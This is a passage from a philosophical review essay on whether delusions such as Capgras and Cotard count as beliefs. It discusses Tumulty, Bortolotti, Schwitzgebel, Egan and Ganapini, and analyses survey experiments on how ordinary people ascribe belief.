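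On the second point, he says that sincere assertion isn't enough for belief, citing Juliet, who argues for racial equality but doesn't react accordingly. Borrowing Frank Ramsey's description of beliefs as maps by which people steer, he says that belief matters because it shapes what people do, feel and assume in general. Asserting something is only one way of steering by it. He thinks Juliet and many deluded people don't steer by a single consistent map.

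This won't persuade someone who thinks, like Zimmerman and Gendler, that Juliet simply believes in equality. But the patient is a better example than Juliet in one respect. Juliet's biased reactions are mostly automatic, and she may be trying to correct them, whereas the patient eats her meals on purpose and makes no effort to stop herself. So one could hold that Juliet believes in equality and still doubt that the patient believes her food is poisoned.

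Bayne had by then moved somewhat closer to Schwitzgebel's view. In his commentary on Marga Reimer, he suspected that the ordinary concept of belief isn't precise enough to settle whether many belief-like states are beliefs, and that the answer matters little if one defines belief by its functional role. He thought it mattered more if believing a claim means committing oneself to its truth. A believer can then be criticized if the claim is false or conflicts with her other beliefs, unlike someone who is only daydreaming.

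This view of belief is a problem for Egan, because Bayne couldn't see what would lie halfway between an attitude that ought to be true and one that needn't be. It is less of a problem for Schwitzgebel, because even if there is no halfway commitment, it may be unclear whether a particular patient has made the full one. Bayne himself thought that in some cases there may be no fact of the matter.

### Not quite believing

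Tumulty's *Delusions and Not-Quite-Beliefs* (2011) replied to Bortolotti's book in the same set of commentaries as Frankish. Bortolotti had argued that delusions are irrational in much the same ways as many everyday beliefs, and that since people count those everyday states as beliefs, they should count delusions as beliefs too. Tumulty accepts the comparison but suggests that neither the delusions nor the everyday states are fully beliefs. The comparison alone can't settle which of them is right.

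Tumulty thinks that if a delusional state isn't a belief, there is often no answer to what else it is, and no need for one. If someone tries to sing "Tea for Two" and keeps missing the notes, nobody has to work out which other song she is singing. In the same way, a patient can fail to believe fully that an impostor has replaced her husband without having some other attitude to that claim. Tumulty uses "in-between belief" to mean only that the patient doesn't fully fit the stereotype for believing the claim, imagining it or any similar attitude, whereas Egan uses "bimagination" to name a special state that a person is definitely in.

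She had given a further reason for this in her other paper. Some people with Capgras delusion say that a loved one is missing but behave as if he were safe. If half-believing were a definite kind of belief, they would have two contradictory beliefs of this kind, that he is missing and that he is safe. Dispositionalists introduced in-between cases partly to avoid describing people this way.

Tumulty also proposes a test for how close someone is to full belief. A believer should be able to respond when others challenge her, even if she has no reasons ready. Tumulty calls this "virtual control". The response needn't be good. Bortolotti had described students who did badly on a reasoning test and then complained that the test was unrealistic. Tumulty counts this complaint as a response, since the students saw that they had something to answer.

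She applies this test to a 1993 study by Alec Buchanan and colleagues, in which an interviewer pointed out something that seemed to contradict each patient's delusion:

| Response | 23 patients who sometimes acted on the delusion | 56 patients who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the contradiction | 9 | 45 |
| Became more or less convinced of the delusion | 12 | 8 |
| Explained the contradiction in a way that fitted the delusion | 1 | 0 |

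(One of Tumulty's papers gives the first group as 33, but 23 fits the total of 79 patients.) Of the 79, 54 ignored the contradiction (about 68%). One would expect a committed believer to explain it away, but only one patient did. This suggests that many of them weren't treating the delusion as something they had to defend. A comparison group would make this more convincing, because ordinary people may also ignore a stranger who questions a belief they feel strongly about. The patients who acted on their delusions ignored the contradiction much less often than the others (39% against 80%), as one would expect if belief-like dispositions tend to occur together.

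A problem for Tumulty's view is that if everyday irrational states aren't fully beliefs, people have far fewer beliefs than they think. The review *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions* raises this objection against several philosophers, including Schwitzgebel, and suggests that they are protecting an idealised notion of belief. Tumulty answers that it can still be reasonable to say that someone believes a claim she doesn't fully believe, partly because this may help her to live up to it. For example, a woman who says that her family matters more than her career might start leaving the office at five if her friends take her at her word. A therapist can also talk about a patient's "belief" while helping her to see how little of her life fits it. Bayne and Pacherie had suggested that the success of therapies that treat delusions as beliefs might be evidence for doxasticism,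 but on Tumulty's view such therapies could work just as well for patients who are in between.

### Intention, responsibility and Bortolotti's reply

In her book, Bortolotti had briefly considered a "sliding scale", on which a state can be more or less of a belief. She rejected it because it would make it harder to say whether a person acted intentionally, and so complicate questions of ethics and policy. Schwitzgebel replied that these questions are complicated in many cases of delusion, and that a theory that made them simple would be misleading. Tumulty added that if people only wanted a rule that was easy to apply, they could count all in-between cases as belief, or none of them.

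In her reply, Bortolotti developed the objection by arguing that whether a patient believes her delusion can affect what others think about her autonomy, her responsibility for her actions and whether doctors may treat her against her will. If these judgements depend on whether someone has beliefs, a yes-or-no notion of belief is more practical than a graded one. Bortolotti admitted that the judgements might not depend so closely on belief, and that autonomy might itself come in degrees.

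Suppose a man with Capgras delusion pushes the "impostor" down the stairs. A court may want to know whether he believed she was a stranger who meant to hurt him. Perhaps he had called her an impostor for months, usually got on well with her, and was terrified on the night he pushed her. These facts bear on his responsibility more directly than the word "believed" does. The court must still reach a verdict, but the law often draws sharp lines where there are none in nature, as with the age of adulthood. Practical needs may justify drawing a line without showing that the man either believed or didn't. Porcher later suggested a similar division of labour, keeping talk of belief for settings such as courts and therapy while researchers study the processes that produce delusions.

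Bortolotti also worried that a sliding scale measures beliefs by how rational they are, which she thinks is a mistake. But she found Schwitzgebel's version, which measures them by their effects, "very plausible". She asked what it means to be in between, and considered that the patient might have a belief with indeterminate content, or a mixture of belief and something else. Neither is exactly what Schwitzgebel and Tumulty mean.

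In her reply, Bortolotti defends "modest doxasticism". On this view, a belief has some connection with the person's other attitudes, some sensitivity to evidence and some tendency to produce action in the right circumstances. If it is the sort of belief that people justify, the person can also give reasons for it. This definition is broad enough to include a dog's belief that there is a squirrel up the oak tree, and the belief of a patient who suspects that the nurses are poisoning her but eats their food, perhaps because depression or flattened emotion keeps her from acting. Because the definition is so broad, Bortolotti sees no obvious advantage in a sliding scale.

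Tumulty had already raised the difficulty that, if it takes so little to believe something, the patient who eats her dinner may also count as believing that the food is safe. Bortolotti treats endorsement as an important sign of belief, so she could answer that the patient endorses only the claim that the food is poisoned. But she also says that people normally show endorsement by acting on a claim as well as by asserting it and giving reasons for it, so this patient endorses the poisoning claim only in part. Bortolotti allows that badly endorsed delusions are borderline cases, and that "in-between believing" may be a useful idea for some people with advanced dementia, but she maintains that most delusions are endorsed well enough to be beliefs. By this point, she and Schwitzgebel agreed that some delusions are borderline and disagreed mainly about how common these are.

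Bortolotti thinks modest doxasticism stays close to the everyday notion of belief, whereas Tumulty thinks many delusions do not count as beliefs by everyday standards. People say things like "he believes he is dead", which seems to favour Bortolotti. But Tumulty suggests they may say this because they know the man is very ill and have stopped expecting him to behave as a believer would. If she is right, they should be less willing to say it about a man they thought was well who behaved the same way.

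## Experiments on whether ordinary people ascribe belief to the deluded, from 2014

Tumulty and Bortolotti disagreed about everyday standards for belief, and one way to study these is to ask people. Schwitzgebel had written that belief ascription starts to break down when words and behaviour diverge as they do in some delusions. He and Tumulty both explain belief by what people ordinarily associate with it, so it would be awkward for them if most people readily said that a man with Capgras delusion believes his wife is an impostor. Egan's view depends less on what people would say, because he thinks patients may be in a state that everyday language has no word for.

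Rose, Buckwalter and Turri (2014), in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions*, reported five experiments on whether ordinary people ascribe belief to the deluded. They concluded that ordinary people see delusions on a single theme as "stereotypical beliefs", and that philosophers need not invent new attitudes for them. The participants were US residents on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who earned 30 cents for a survey of about two minutes.

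### Don says that Katherine is an impostor

In the first experiment, 121 people read about Don, who recovers well from a brain injury but tells friends, family and doctors that an impostor has replaced his wife, Katherine. In one version he still eats with her, goes to the movies with her and sleeps in the same bed. In the other he refuses to do any of this. Some participants answered yes or no to "Does Don believe that Katherine is an imposter?" Others answered "At least on some level, does Don think that Katherine is an imposter?"

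Between 90% and 100% of each group said yes, and Don's behaviour made no significant difference. With only about 30 people in each group, and nearly all of them saying yes, a modest difference would have been hard to detect.

The second experiment varied how often Don spoke. All 202 participants read that he went on living normally with Katherine. In one version he told her once that she was an impostor and never said it again, and in the other he said it every day from then on. Each participant rated one statement from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree), with 0 for "neutral". These were the average ratings:

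| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| He believes she is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| He thinks she is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| He believes she is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| He thinks she is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

(The averages of 0.19 and −0.35 did not differ significantly from neutral.)

Don's daily remark moved people from mildly denying that he believed Katherine was an impostor to agreeing that he did, although he treated her the same way in both versions. Rose and colleagues infer that people give more weight to repeated assertion than to a long record of behaviour. But the average rating of 1.54 was about halfway between "somewhat agree" and "agree", and the experiment had no ordinary believer for comparison, so it is hard to say whether people would rate a typical belief the same way.

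In the third experiment, 55 people read the version with the daily remark and rated both the impostor statement and the wife statement. Those asked what Don "thinks" agreed with both on average (1.63 for impostor and 0.70 for wife). Rose and colleagues take this to show that people are willing to ascribe contradictory beliefs to him. If so, everyday usage gives little support to Tumulty's wish to avoid describing patients this way. However, averages don't show how many individuals agreed with both statements, and the contradiction disappeared among those asked what Don "believes". They averaged 0.96 for impostor and −0.50 for wife, and the wife rating was not significantly different from neutral.

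Participants' ratings of what Don believes also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.89 points for each statement. The average for "wife" therefore fell near the middle largely because they disagreed, not because most of them chose "neutral". Schwitzgebel could say that people often disagree like this about unclear cases.

### Imagining, and a man who is not ill

Participants might say that Don believes Katherine is an impostor simply because they haven't been offered a better description. Rose and colleagues therefore asked another 137 people to choose between belief and imagination. When the options were that Don "at least on some level thinks" it or "is just imagining" it, 90% chose thinking. When the options were "actually believes" and "just imagines", only 63% chose believing.

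That is still a majority, but more than a third preferred "just imagines". They may not have meant what Currie means by imagining, however. In everyday English, "you're just imagining it" often means "you're wrong about that", and you can say it to someone who plainly believes what he is saying.

The fifth experiment bears on Tumulty's suggestion that people say "he believes he is dead" only because they know the man is ill. The 120 participants read that Don told his boss, either once or every day, that the boss was really a foreign spy. Don had either a rare delusional disorder or a rare passion for mystery novels. On what appears to be a scale from 1 to 7, people's agreement that he believed it averaged:

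| | Says it once | Says it every day |
|---|---|---|
| Don has a delusional disorder | 3.53 | 5.43 |
| Don loves mystery novels | 3.37 | 4.27 |

Repetition raised the ratings in both cases, so its effect isn't confined to delusion. People were also more willing to ascribe the belief to the ill man than to the well one, as Tumulty would expect. But this isn't a fair test of her suggestion, because a man who loves mystery novels might be playing a game, and the story doesn't describe how either man treated his boss.

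Rose and colleagues also timed the answers, because people usually take longer to classify unusual examples of a category. Answers took an average of 11.35 seconds for the ill man and 10.74 for the novel reader, and the difference was not significant. They conclude that people aren't reluctant to ascribe belief to the deluded. But individual times varied so much that a hesitation of a second or two could have gone unnoticed, and the novel reader is also an unusual case, which makes him a poor standard for comparison.

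### The same story in 22 countries

In *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*, Rose, Machery and colleagues (2017) reported giving the story of Don and Katherine to 5,788 people in 22 countries and 17 languages. Most participants lived in industrialised societies, but two of the samples came from the Bedouin in Israel and the Nasa people of Colombia. The researchers excluded 234 people who misunderstood the story, leaving 5,554 answers.

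Participants read either that Don now avoided Katherine, as his words would suggest, or that he lived with her as before. They then chose between "Don believes that Katherine is an imposter" and "Don does not believe that Katherine is an imposter". Overall, 91% ascribed the belief when his behaviour matched his words, and 80% did so when it didn't.

The results differed from place to place, and one can work out the percentages from the published test statistics. For each site, the researchers tested whether the share ascribing belief differed from 50%. If *k* out of *n* people ascribe belief, the statistic is

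χ² = (2*k* − *n*)² / *n*.

The 200 Iranian participants fit two groups of 100. When Don avoided Katherine, χ² was 16, so (2*k* − 100)² = 1,600 and *k* = 70. When he lived with her as before, χ² was 0.16, which makes *k* either 48 or 52. The same calculation gives the other figures in this table:

| Site | Participants | Ascribed belief when Don avoided Katherine | Ascribed belief when he lived with her as before |
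|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 248 | 99% | 93% |
| France | 429 | 85% | 90% |
| India | 184 | 91% | 81% |
| Japan | 388 | 94% | 78% |
| Mongolia | 170 | 94% | 67% |
| Guangzhou, China | 164 | 95% | 61% |
| Iran | 200 | 70% | about 50% |

Don's behaviour made a significant difference in 16 of the 26 samples, though the difference was usually small. When Don lived normally with Katherine, significantly more than 50% of participants ascribed belief to him in every sample except those from Iran and Guangzhou.

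Rose and colleagues propose that people judge what someone believes by what that person sincerely asserts, and look at behaviour only if there is no such assertion. They suggest that this may be a universal principle.

This seems too strong. If everyone followed the principle, Don's behaviour should have made no difference, but the figure fell by 11 percentage points overall and by 34 in Guangzhou. Rose and colleagues allow that a minority of people, larger in some places than in others, may not rank the evidence this way. The earlier experiment is also a problem for the principle, because people tended to deny that Don believed Katherine was an impostor when he had said so only once. Perhaps they assumed that he was insincere or had later changed his mind, but they may have done so partly because of how he behaved.

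Sincerity raises a similar difficulty. People often judge whether someone means what he says by watching what he does, so behaviour might affect their judgement of sincerity before they consider belief. Rose and colleagues answer that people can often recognise sincerity in other ways. They informally asked 25 English speakers about Don, and all of them thought he was probably sincere.

Another objection, from some linguists, is that many languages have no word that means quite the same as "believe". Rose and colleagues reply that their claim concerns the standard dictionary translations. They accept that some of the world's roughly 6,000 languages may work differently.

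### Nobody could answer "in between"

None of these experiments let participants say that Don was in between believing and not believing. The first experiment and the international one offered only two answers, and the one about imagination offered no answer that mixed belief and imagination. The rating scales had a neutral midpoint, but participants might choose it because they had no opinion or thought the story left out too much.

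A forced choice can hide a widely shared judgement that a case is unclear. Suppose 100 people all think "believes" describes Don rather poorly, but better than "does not believe" does. If they have to choose, all 100 will say that he believes, just as they would if they thought he was a perfect example of a believer.

If people thought that Don was exactly midway between believing and not believing, we would expect roughly half of them to choose each answer, as they did in Iran. In most places, though, a large majority said that he believed. So if ordinary people do regard him as an in-between case, they probably think he is much closer to believing than to not believing.

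The story may also make Don seem more like a believer than some real patients do. It describes a few shared routines, but not whether he worries about his real wife or looks for her. A man might go on living with an impostor he liked. DS, a patient with a similar history whom Rose and colleagues describe, said of the supposed impostor, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father". The woman who calmly eats food she says is poisoned would be a harder test. Rose and colleagues suggested extending the research to Cotard delusion, schizophrenia, religious belief and implicit racism.

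An experiment by Blake Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel gives some idea of how people might ascribe belief in cases of implicit racism. They described a well-meaning professor, much like Juliet, with an unconscious bias against certain students. Of the participants, 63% agreed that she knew these students were as capable as the others, but only 23% agreed that she believed it. Buckwalter, Rose and Turri (2015), in *Belief through Thick and Thin*, mention this result but set it aside, because moral disapproval can affect what people say about someone's knowledge and beliefs. Even so, the result suggests that people don't always judge what a person believes by her considered view alone.

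### Thin and thick belief

Buckwalter, Rose and Turri wanted to explain why people sometimes say that a person knows something without believing it, which most philosophers think is impossible. They suggest that "believe" has two everyday senses. Having a thin belief just means taking something to be true and storing it as information. A thick belief is a thin belief plus some emotion or motivation. For example, the person might endorse the claim, say it openly, be glad that it is true or act to promote it.

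One of their examples is Michael, a politician who knows all the arguments for helping the poor and used to make speeches about it. He does nothing to support a crucial aid bill, although he would lose almost nothing by doing so. They feel torn about whether he believes the bill is important. On their account, he has the thin belief but not the thick one.

To test the distinction, they used a story about Karen, whose parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe. She still holds this view, but answers "true" in a physics exam when asked whether the earth revolves around the sun. Only 11% of participants said she believed that the earth revolves around the sun. When the story added that she later defended her answer to friends, 61% said she believed this. With the original story, 66% agreed that "at least on some level" she thought that the earth revolves around the sun.

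In one case, a student who had done no work guessed the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Only 28% of participants agreed that "at least on some level" he thought it was correct, so people don't simply say yes to any question containing that phrase.

The distinction between thin and thick belief could explain many of the judgements about Don without positing a new attitude. When he calls Katherine an impostor every day, people ascribe to him both a thin and a thick belief that she is one. They also ascribe a thin belief that she is his wife, but are divided about whether he has the thick one. A philosopher who feels that Don doesn't really believe his delusion and a participant who says he does might be using "believe" in different senses.

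Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that the distinction between thin and thick belief could help representationalists. A person either has a mental representation or doesn't, which makes it hard to see how she could half-believe anything. But the feelings and motivation that make a belief thick come in degrees. A patient could therefore fully have the thin belief that the nurses are poisoning her while being in between having and lacking the thick one.

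A person can thicken a belief by asserting it or by acting on it, so calling a belief "thick" doesn't tell us which they do. She asserts hers but doesn't act on it. Don likewise says that Katherine is an impostor but acts as though she were his wife, so he seems to have thickened two contradictory beliefs in different ways.

The wording of the questions also makes the results harder to interpret. English speakers often say "at least on some level" when they think someone half-believes something, and the phrase may be the closest any participant came to an intermediate answer. Participants applied it both to the claim that Katherine is an impostor and to the claim that she is Don's wife, which Schwitzgebel could take as a fair everyday description of an in-between case.

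### From the word to the patient

Surveys like these are good evidence about the ordinary concept of belief, and Rose and colleagues claim no more for their 2014 experiments. They accept that a philosopher might argue for using the word differently, or that a scientist might study how delusions arise without using the everyday concept. Asking thousands of people about Don can't reveal what a real patient feels when he looks at his wife, or whether he draws conclusions from what he says about her. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who think that cognitive science should determine what beliefs are, could accept every result without changing their theory.

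Schwitzgebel can't separate the two questions so easily, because he equates believing something with matching the stereotype for that belief. If people's stereotype of believing something consists mainly of saying it sincerely and often, a patient who does this matches the stereotype well, and so believes her delusion. The surveys would then help to settle what she believes, without adding to what is known about her behaviour or experience.

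He has two replies. The first is that people's willingness to say "he believes it" doesn't show everything they associate with believing. Participants who said Don believed it might still have expected a believer to look for his missing wife, and been surprised to hear that he hadn't. To find out, one would have to ask them what they expected Don to do and feel, as well as which word they would use.

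The other reply is that Schwitzgebel offers his account as a useful way to think about belief, so he could keep a demanding stereotype even if most people have a looser one. But he would then be recommending a change in how people use the word "belief", and could no longer say that ordinary belief ascription breaks down in cases like Don's.

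## Whether a new attitude category is principled or ad hoc

Egan can accept that most people say Don believes his wife is an impostor, because he never thought everyday language had a word for bimagination. But he needs a reason other than everyday language to think people have such a state. His main evidence is the behaviour of people with circumscribed delusions, and he designed the category to fit that behaviour.

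Noordhof, citing a 2013 chapter by the philosopher Robert Matthews, calls bimagination "tailor-made". Nobody has described its effects in other people or situations, so psychologists have little reason to add it to their list of mental states. Noordhof thinks that anyone who denies that delusions are beliefs must choose between an account that fits the patients and one that is informative about them. Learning that someone is imagining something is informative because imagining has well-known effects, but many patients don't show those effects. A hybrid state can fit the patients closely, but only because its inventor chooses its effects to match.

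Porcher (2018), in *The Doxastic Status of Delusion and the Limits of Folk Psychology*, asks why Egan doesn't simply say that delusion is its own type of attitude, with whatever features it has. One could then posit a Capgras attitude and a Cotard attitude, each of which would fit its patients perfectly, but we would learn nothing from positing them.

A small calculation shows why a perfect fit can count for so little. Suppose that bimagination makes the 30 possible mixtures of belief's role and imagining's role equally likely, so that it gives any one of them a probability of 1/30. Suppose also that a rival theory allows only four patterns, equally likely, and that a patient shows one of these four, which is also one of the 30 mixtures. The observation then favours the rival by a factor of

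(1/4) ÷ (1/30) = 7.5.

Both theories fit the patient, but the fit supports bimagination less. Of the 32 patterns a patient could have shown, 28 would have refuted the rival theory and only two would have refuted bimagination. This comparison uses an invented assumption that the patterns are equally probable, but any theory that allows nearly every pattern gains little support from fitting one.

### Does imagining shade into believing?

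Bimagination would look less contrived if mixed states were common in healthy people. In 2013, Susanna Schellenberg argued that belief and imagination lie on a continuum. One of her examples, as Sinhababu explains, is a pair of children absorbed in a duel with sticks. A child who wants to win swings at her friend without stopping to work out that hitting him counts as killing a rival in the game. Her imagining leads her to act as smoothly as a belief would. Method actors and people in live role-playing games can become absorbed in the same way. Schellenberg thinks that people can slide from pure imagining into states that are at least partly like belief, and that this requires states in between.

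If she is right, we should expect to find mixed roles. But her view doesn't fit very well with Egan's. He said that mixtures are rare because they are harmful, whereas on her view children have them whenever a game gets exciting.

A single line from imagining to believing also predicts the wrong pattern for delusions. Someone halfway along it should presumably have most of belief's effects at about half strength, as Nora did when she was unsure when the library closed. The patient who firmly says that her food is poisoned and calmly eats it has one effect in full and lacks another. Describing her state requires several dimensions, so that assertion, action and feeling can vary separately. Currie and Nicholas Jones suggested something like this in a 2006 paper that Porcher quotes. They thought that beliefs and imaginings might be "vague clusterings in a space" that also contains many unnamed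 states. This picture of the mind is plausible, but it allows for any pattern, so it doesn't make bimagination more informative.

Sam Liao and Tyler Doggett object to the continuum itself. They describe a mother whose daughter drags her into a game of cops and robbers, and who gradually gets so caught up in being a cop that she stops thinking of it as a game. If her state had become partly a belief that she is a cop, she would be partly irrational, and might even wonder why the police department hasn't paid her. Since she shows no such irrationality, Liao and Doggett think she is just imagining more vividly.

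Egan can answer that a state may guide what the mother does in the living room without affecting what she thinks about her bank account. Delusions are often circumscribed in much the same way. But the mother would tell a visitor that she was playing. Her absorption in the game shows that imagining can drive quick, unreflective action, not that it can lead someone to assert what she imagines as a fact about the real world. Patients do assert their delusions as fact, which is why it was hard to call delusions imaginings in the first place.

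Sinhababu explains the smooth transition differently, by comparing imagining to perceiving. When he is hungry and sees food on his plate, he at once believes that he can eat it, and nobody infers that there must be something halfway between seeing and believing. Likewise, the mother may see her daughter as a robber and at once believe that catching her would count as catching a robber in the game. Smoking causes cancer, but nothing lies on a continuum between the two. This point about causes seems right. There may still be intermediate states, but it removes Schellenberg's reason for saying that there must be.

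Kind's example of the bereaved partner challenges the idea of a continuum. He already believes that the woman is dead, although the belief hasn't sunk in. People whose beliefs have sunk in to different degrees could therefore be arranged in a series, and all of them would be believers. As Noordhof points out, we could find such a series without knowing whether the state itself changes along the way or whether circumstances increasingly keep a belief from having its effects. The person's later reaction may help to distinguish these possibilities. When the partner remembers that the woman is dead, he is shaken and corrects himself. If a patient remembers that she has called her food poisoned and feels no need to correct anything, it is harder to say that her belief just needs time to sink in.

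### Believing in pictures

Myers, in *Imaginative Beliefs*, defends a category that also spans imagination and belief, but without mixing two attitudes. Myers distinguishes the attitude a person takes to a claim from the format in which her mind represents it. Believing is an attitude. "Imagining" can mean the attitude of entertaining something without taking it to be true, or just thinking in images. Someone can think in images and believe what the images represent.

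In Myers's main example, Madelyn has leftover soup and wonders which container to use. She pictures herself pouring it into a large one, sees that it fits, and reaches for that container. Her imagining responds to evidence, since she would have pictured more soup if she had seen from another angle that the pot held more. She can infer from it, for example, that the soup will fill less than three quarters of the container. It also guides what she does and says. Myers concludes that this imagining is a belief, and adds that people would criticise Madelyn if she had let wishful thinking affect it, as they criticise unjustified beliefs but not daydreams.

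An imaginative belief guides action as other beliefs do, so it wouldn't explain why a patient eats food that she says is poisoned. Myers mentions delusions only as disputed borderline cases of belief, along with implicit attitudes and religious convictions, but the distinction is useful here. A man who vividly pictures worms eating his bones may believe what he pictures, so his delusion need not be even partly an imagining in the sense that matters to Egan.

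Myers's argument is also a good example of how to support an unfamiliar category. Myers starts from things that healthy people do every day, explains which effects the state has, and then argues that one state explains them better than an imagining plus a separate belief. Egan gives much less of this kind of support for bimagination.

### Four tests

The complaints about bimagination suggest four requirements for any proposed category. There should be evidence for it from outside delusion, because otherwise it may fit delusion only because it was designed to. It should lead to some prediction that its rivals don't make. It should come with at least an outline of the mechanism that produces the state and gives it its unusual effects. It should also explain delusions better than the simpler idea that the patient has a belief and something keeps it from showing.

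Noordhof states this last requirement from the non-doxasticist's side, saying that the gaps in a patient's behaviour should follow more naturally from the proposed state than from the excuses needed if the patient had a belief. Noordhof adds that a person in the proposed state should still seem deluded, which would rule out mere daydreaming.

| Test | Bimagination | Acceptance | In-between believing |
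|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from outside delusion | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| A prediction that rivals don't make | None definite yet | Yes, about deliberate and habitual action | None, and it doesn't aim at one |
| A mechanism | None of its own | In outline, with a gap for distressing delusions | None, and it is compatible with many |
| Better than belief with an excuse | Describes the patient without excuses but explains little more | For some patients | As a description, when no good excuse is available |

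Bimagination does poorly mainly because Egan did not specify its effects. The best evidence for it from outside delusion is absorption in games, but people absorbed in games don't sincerely assert what they imagine. Egan could strengthen the proposal by saying that the state always leaves assertion intact and always weakens action and inference together. Doctors could then look for patients in whom only one of the two was weakened. The missing feeling of familiarity in Capgras delusion could equally cause a belief, so it isn't a mechanism for bimagination in particular.

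Cohen and Bratman did not tailor acceptance to delusions, since they described it for other purposes. Because acceptance already had a known role, Frankish's account leads to a definite prediction about deliberate and habitual action.

But a theorist can apply a respectable category in an ad hoc way. If they say that a woman accepts that she is dead because this meets some emotional need, and the only sign of the need is the delusion, they have tailored the need to the case. Dub's appeal to cognitive feelings avoids this problem because there is some separate evidence for such feelings. But the feelings might lead to belief as easily as to acceptance, so acceptance loses some of its advantage over the view that the delusion is a belief with an excuse.

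The charge of being ad hoc applies differently to in-between believing because Schwitzgebel doesn't posit a state. A state invented to explain a patient's behaviour may turn out not to exist. Calling the patient a borderline case avoids that risk, and it would be odd to ask for the mechanism of being in between. His evidence also comes from varied cases outside delusion, ranging from half-forgotten surnames to implicit racism.

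Noordhof objects that in-between believing doesn't help to explain anything. He considers a version of Juliet, a character from a 2013 paper by Schwitzgebel. She says that all races are equally beautiful but responds more strongly to beauty in white people. If she is among liberal friends whose good opinion she wants, she may be hiding a belief that white people are more beautiful. If she has no such motive, she may believe that all races are equally beautiful but find white people's looks more emotionally engaging. Noordhof thinks that either account explains her behaviour better than saying that she half-believes each claim.

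These accounts do explain more, and one could test them by seeing what Juliet says when nobody whose opinion matters to her is listening. Schwitzgebel could welcome the test, since he would want to describe whether she speaks differently in private. He doesn't need to offer "in between" as the reason a patient eats her dinner, which would be a mistake.

### Alief and the opposite problem

Gendler had plenty of evidence for alief from outside delusion when she introduced it in 2008. Visitors to a glass walkway high above the Grand Canyon may be sure that it is safe and still tremble and shrink back. Gendler says that they believe it is safe but have an alief whose content is roughly that they are high up and in danger and should get off. An alief combines a representation of the situation, a feeling and an urge to act. It works by habit and association, whatever the person thinks on reflection.

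The main criticism is that this bundle isn't a single kind of mental state. Psychologists already recognise representations, feelings and urges, and these can occur in other combinations. If a visitor sees the drop, feels afraid and wants to step back, it isn't clear what is left for an alief to explain. Currie and Anna Ichino argued along these lines in 2012. Mandelbaum also questioned what aliefs represent. If an alief is only a string of associations, it seems too crude to explain why people respond so sensibly to the supposed danger. But if it represents the walkway as dangerous, it looks like an ordinary belief that conflicts with another one.

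A new attitude category can apply widely and still be unjustified. Gendler has to show that her many cases have something in common, whereas Egan has to show that his category applies beyond the one kind of case he has.

Alief wouldn't replace bimagination in any case. The visitor on the walkway has a sensible considered judgement and an odd automatic reaction, whereas the man with Capgras delusion has a bizarre considered judgement. He might believe his wife is an impostor but keep an old alief that she is his wife, which would explain why he is still gentle with her. But people with Capgras delusion seem to have lost the automatic feeling of familiarity, so one would have to explain why his gentle habits survived without it.

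### When does an excuse become ad hoc?

Doxasticists can also adjust their explanation to suit each patient. If fear of hospital doesn't explain why a man fails to look for his missing wife, they can cite low motivation, and if he is full of energy, they can say he is avoiding a painful subject.

A doxasticist who will excuse a gap in any of the five parts of belief's role allows for 2⁵ = 32 patterns, two more than bimagination does. If she instead says in advance that low motivation is the only excuse, and that it can affect only action and emotion, she allows for 2² = 4 patterns, the same number as the rival theory that did 7.5 times better than bimagination in the earlier calculation. Each further part that she is willing to excuse doubles the number.

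The best excuses are supported by evidence other than the gap they explain. If fear of hospital keeps a man from going to the police, we would expect him to be more willing to do things that don't carry that risk, such as asking his wife's sister in confidence when she last saw her. We would also expect him to go to the police if he becomes convinced that they won't have him committed. If he does neither, the fear may be real, but it probably isn't what stops him.

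Carolina Flores similarly appealed to hidden abilities in 2021 to explain why patients resist evidence. She argued that belief requires only the capacity to respond rationally to evidence, and that people with delusions have this capacity. Strange experiences, strong motives or biases "mask" it, much as an injury can stop a good runner from finishing ten kilometres in under 40 minutes. She pointed out that patients often avoid evidence against the delusion, as if they were afraid it might persuade them, and that some give up their delusions in therapy.

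Noordhof replies that an injured runner who has to stop in pain before two miles can't currently run two miles. When lasting features of a person make her fail reliably, we have reason to deny that she has the capacity. Success in therapy doesn't show that a patient had the capacity all along. She may have gained it during therapy, or her success may have been luck, as when someone throws one dart and hits the bullseye.

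This is a good reply, but it creates a problem for Noordhof's own preference for excusing conditions. If a lasting injury counts against the capacity to run, a lasting loss of motivation would seem to count against the disposition to act on a delusion. Noordhof suggests that patients may be anxious about thinking through what their delusions imply. This could excuse a frightened patient who changes the subject, but not one who cheerfully discusses the poison and then eats her lunch, unless she showed some other sign of anxiety. The excuses seem strongest for short-lived conditions and for patients who act once the obstacle is gone.

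### Ganapini's minimal account

Ganapini, in *A Minimalist Threshold for Epistemically Irrational Beliefs*, raises a further objection to the appeal to masks. Sometimes a mask leaves a capacity intact but stops it from having its effect, as padding stops a fragile pot from breaking. But depression can damage a man's ability to see how much other people love him, and he can still believe that they don't. So people can have beliefs that they are currently unable to revise.

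Masks also don't help us tell belief from imagination. A child who pretends that a banana is a phone will stop when the game ends and agree that it is a banana. Her pretence wouldn't be a belief even if we said that the game had masked her capacity to respond to evidence. We already have to know what a belief is to tell whether something is masking a belief or helping someone to imagine.

Ganapini proposes that a state is a belief only if a person who notices that it conflicts with their other thoughts is motivated to remove the conflict, even by irrational means such as making up a reason or avoiding the evidence. People can imagine conflicting things without this motivation. For example, a director who is shooting two films can imagine one thing on one set and the opposite on the other, and the conflict doesn't bother her even though she knows about it.

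By this standard, some delusions look much like beliefs. In a 1994 case report, a woman said that an impostor had replaced her son. When someone pointed out how alike the two men looked, she said that the impostor was smaller and had different-coloured eyes, and that her real son would not kiss her. Esmé Weijun Wang, the writer with Cotard delusion, wrote that she came to avoid evidence that she was alive. Porcher describes another Cotard patient, JK, who told her interviewers that she could feel her heart beat. When they suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, she answered that she had such feelings even though she was dead, so they couldn't be evidence of that. Her argument is terrible, but she noticed the conflict and tried to deal with it.

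Ganapini presents this as a necessary condition for belief, but some of her remarks also treat discomfort and attempts to cope with it as enough to show that a state is a belief. They aren't enough, because a novelist may be upset by a hole in her plot and work hard to repair it without believing the story. The useful evidence is how a patient such as JK deals with conflicts between her delusion and what she takes to be true of the real world.

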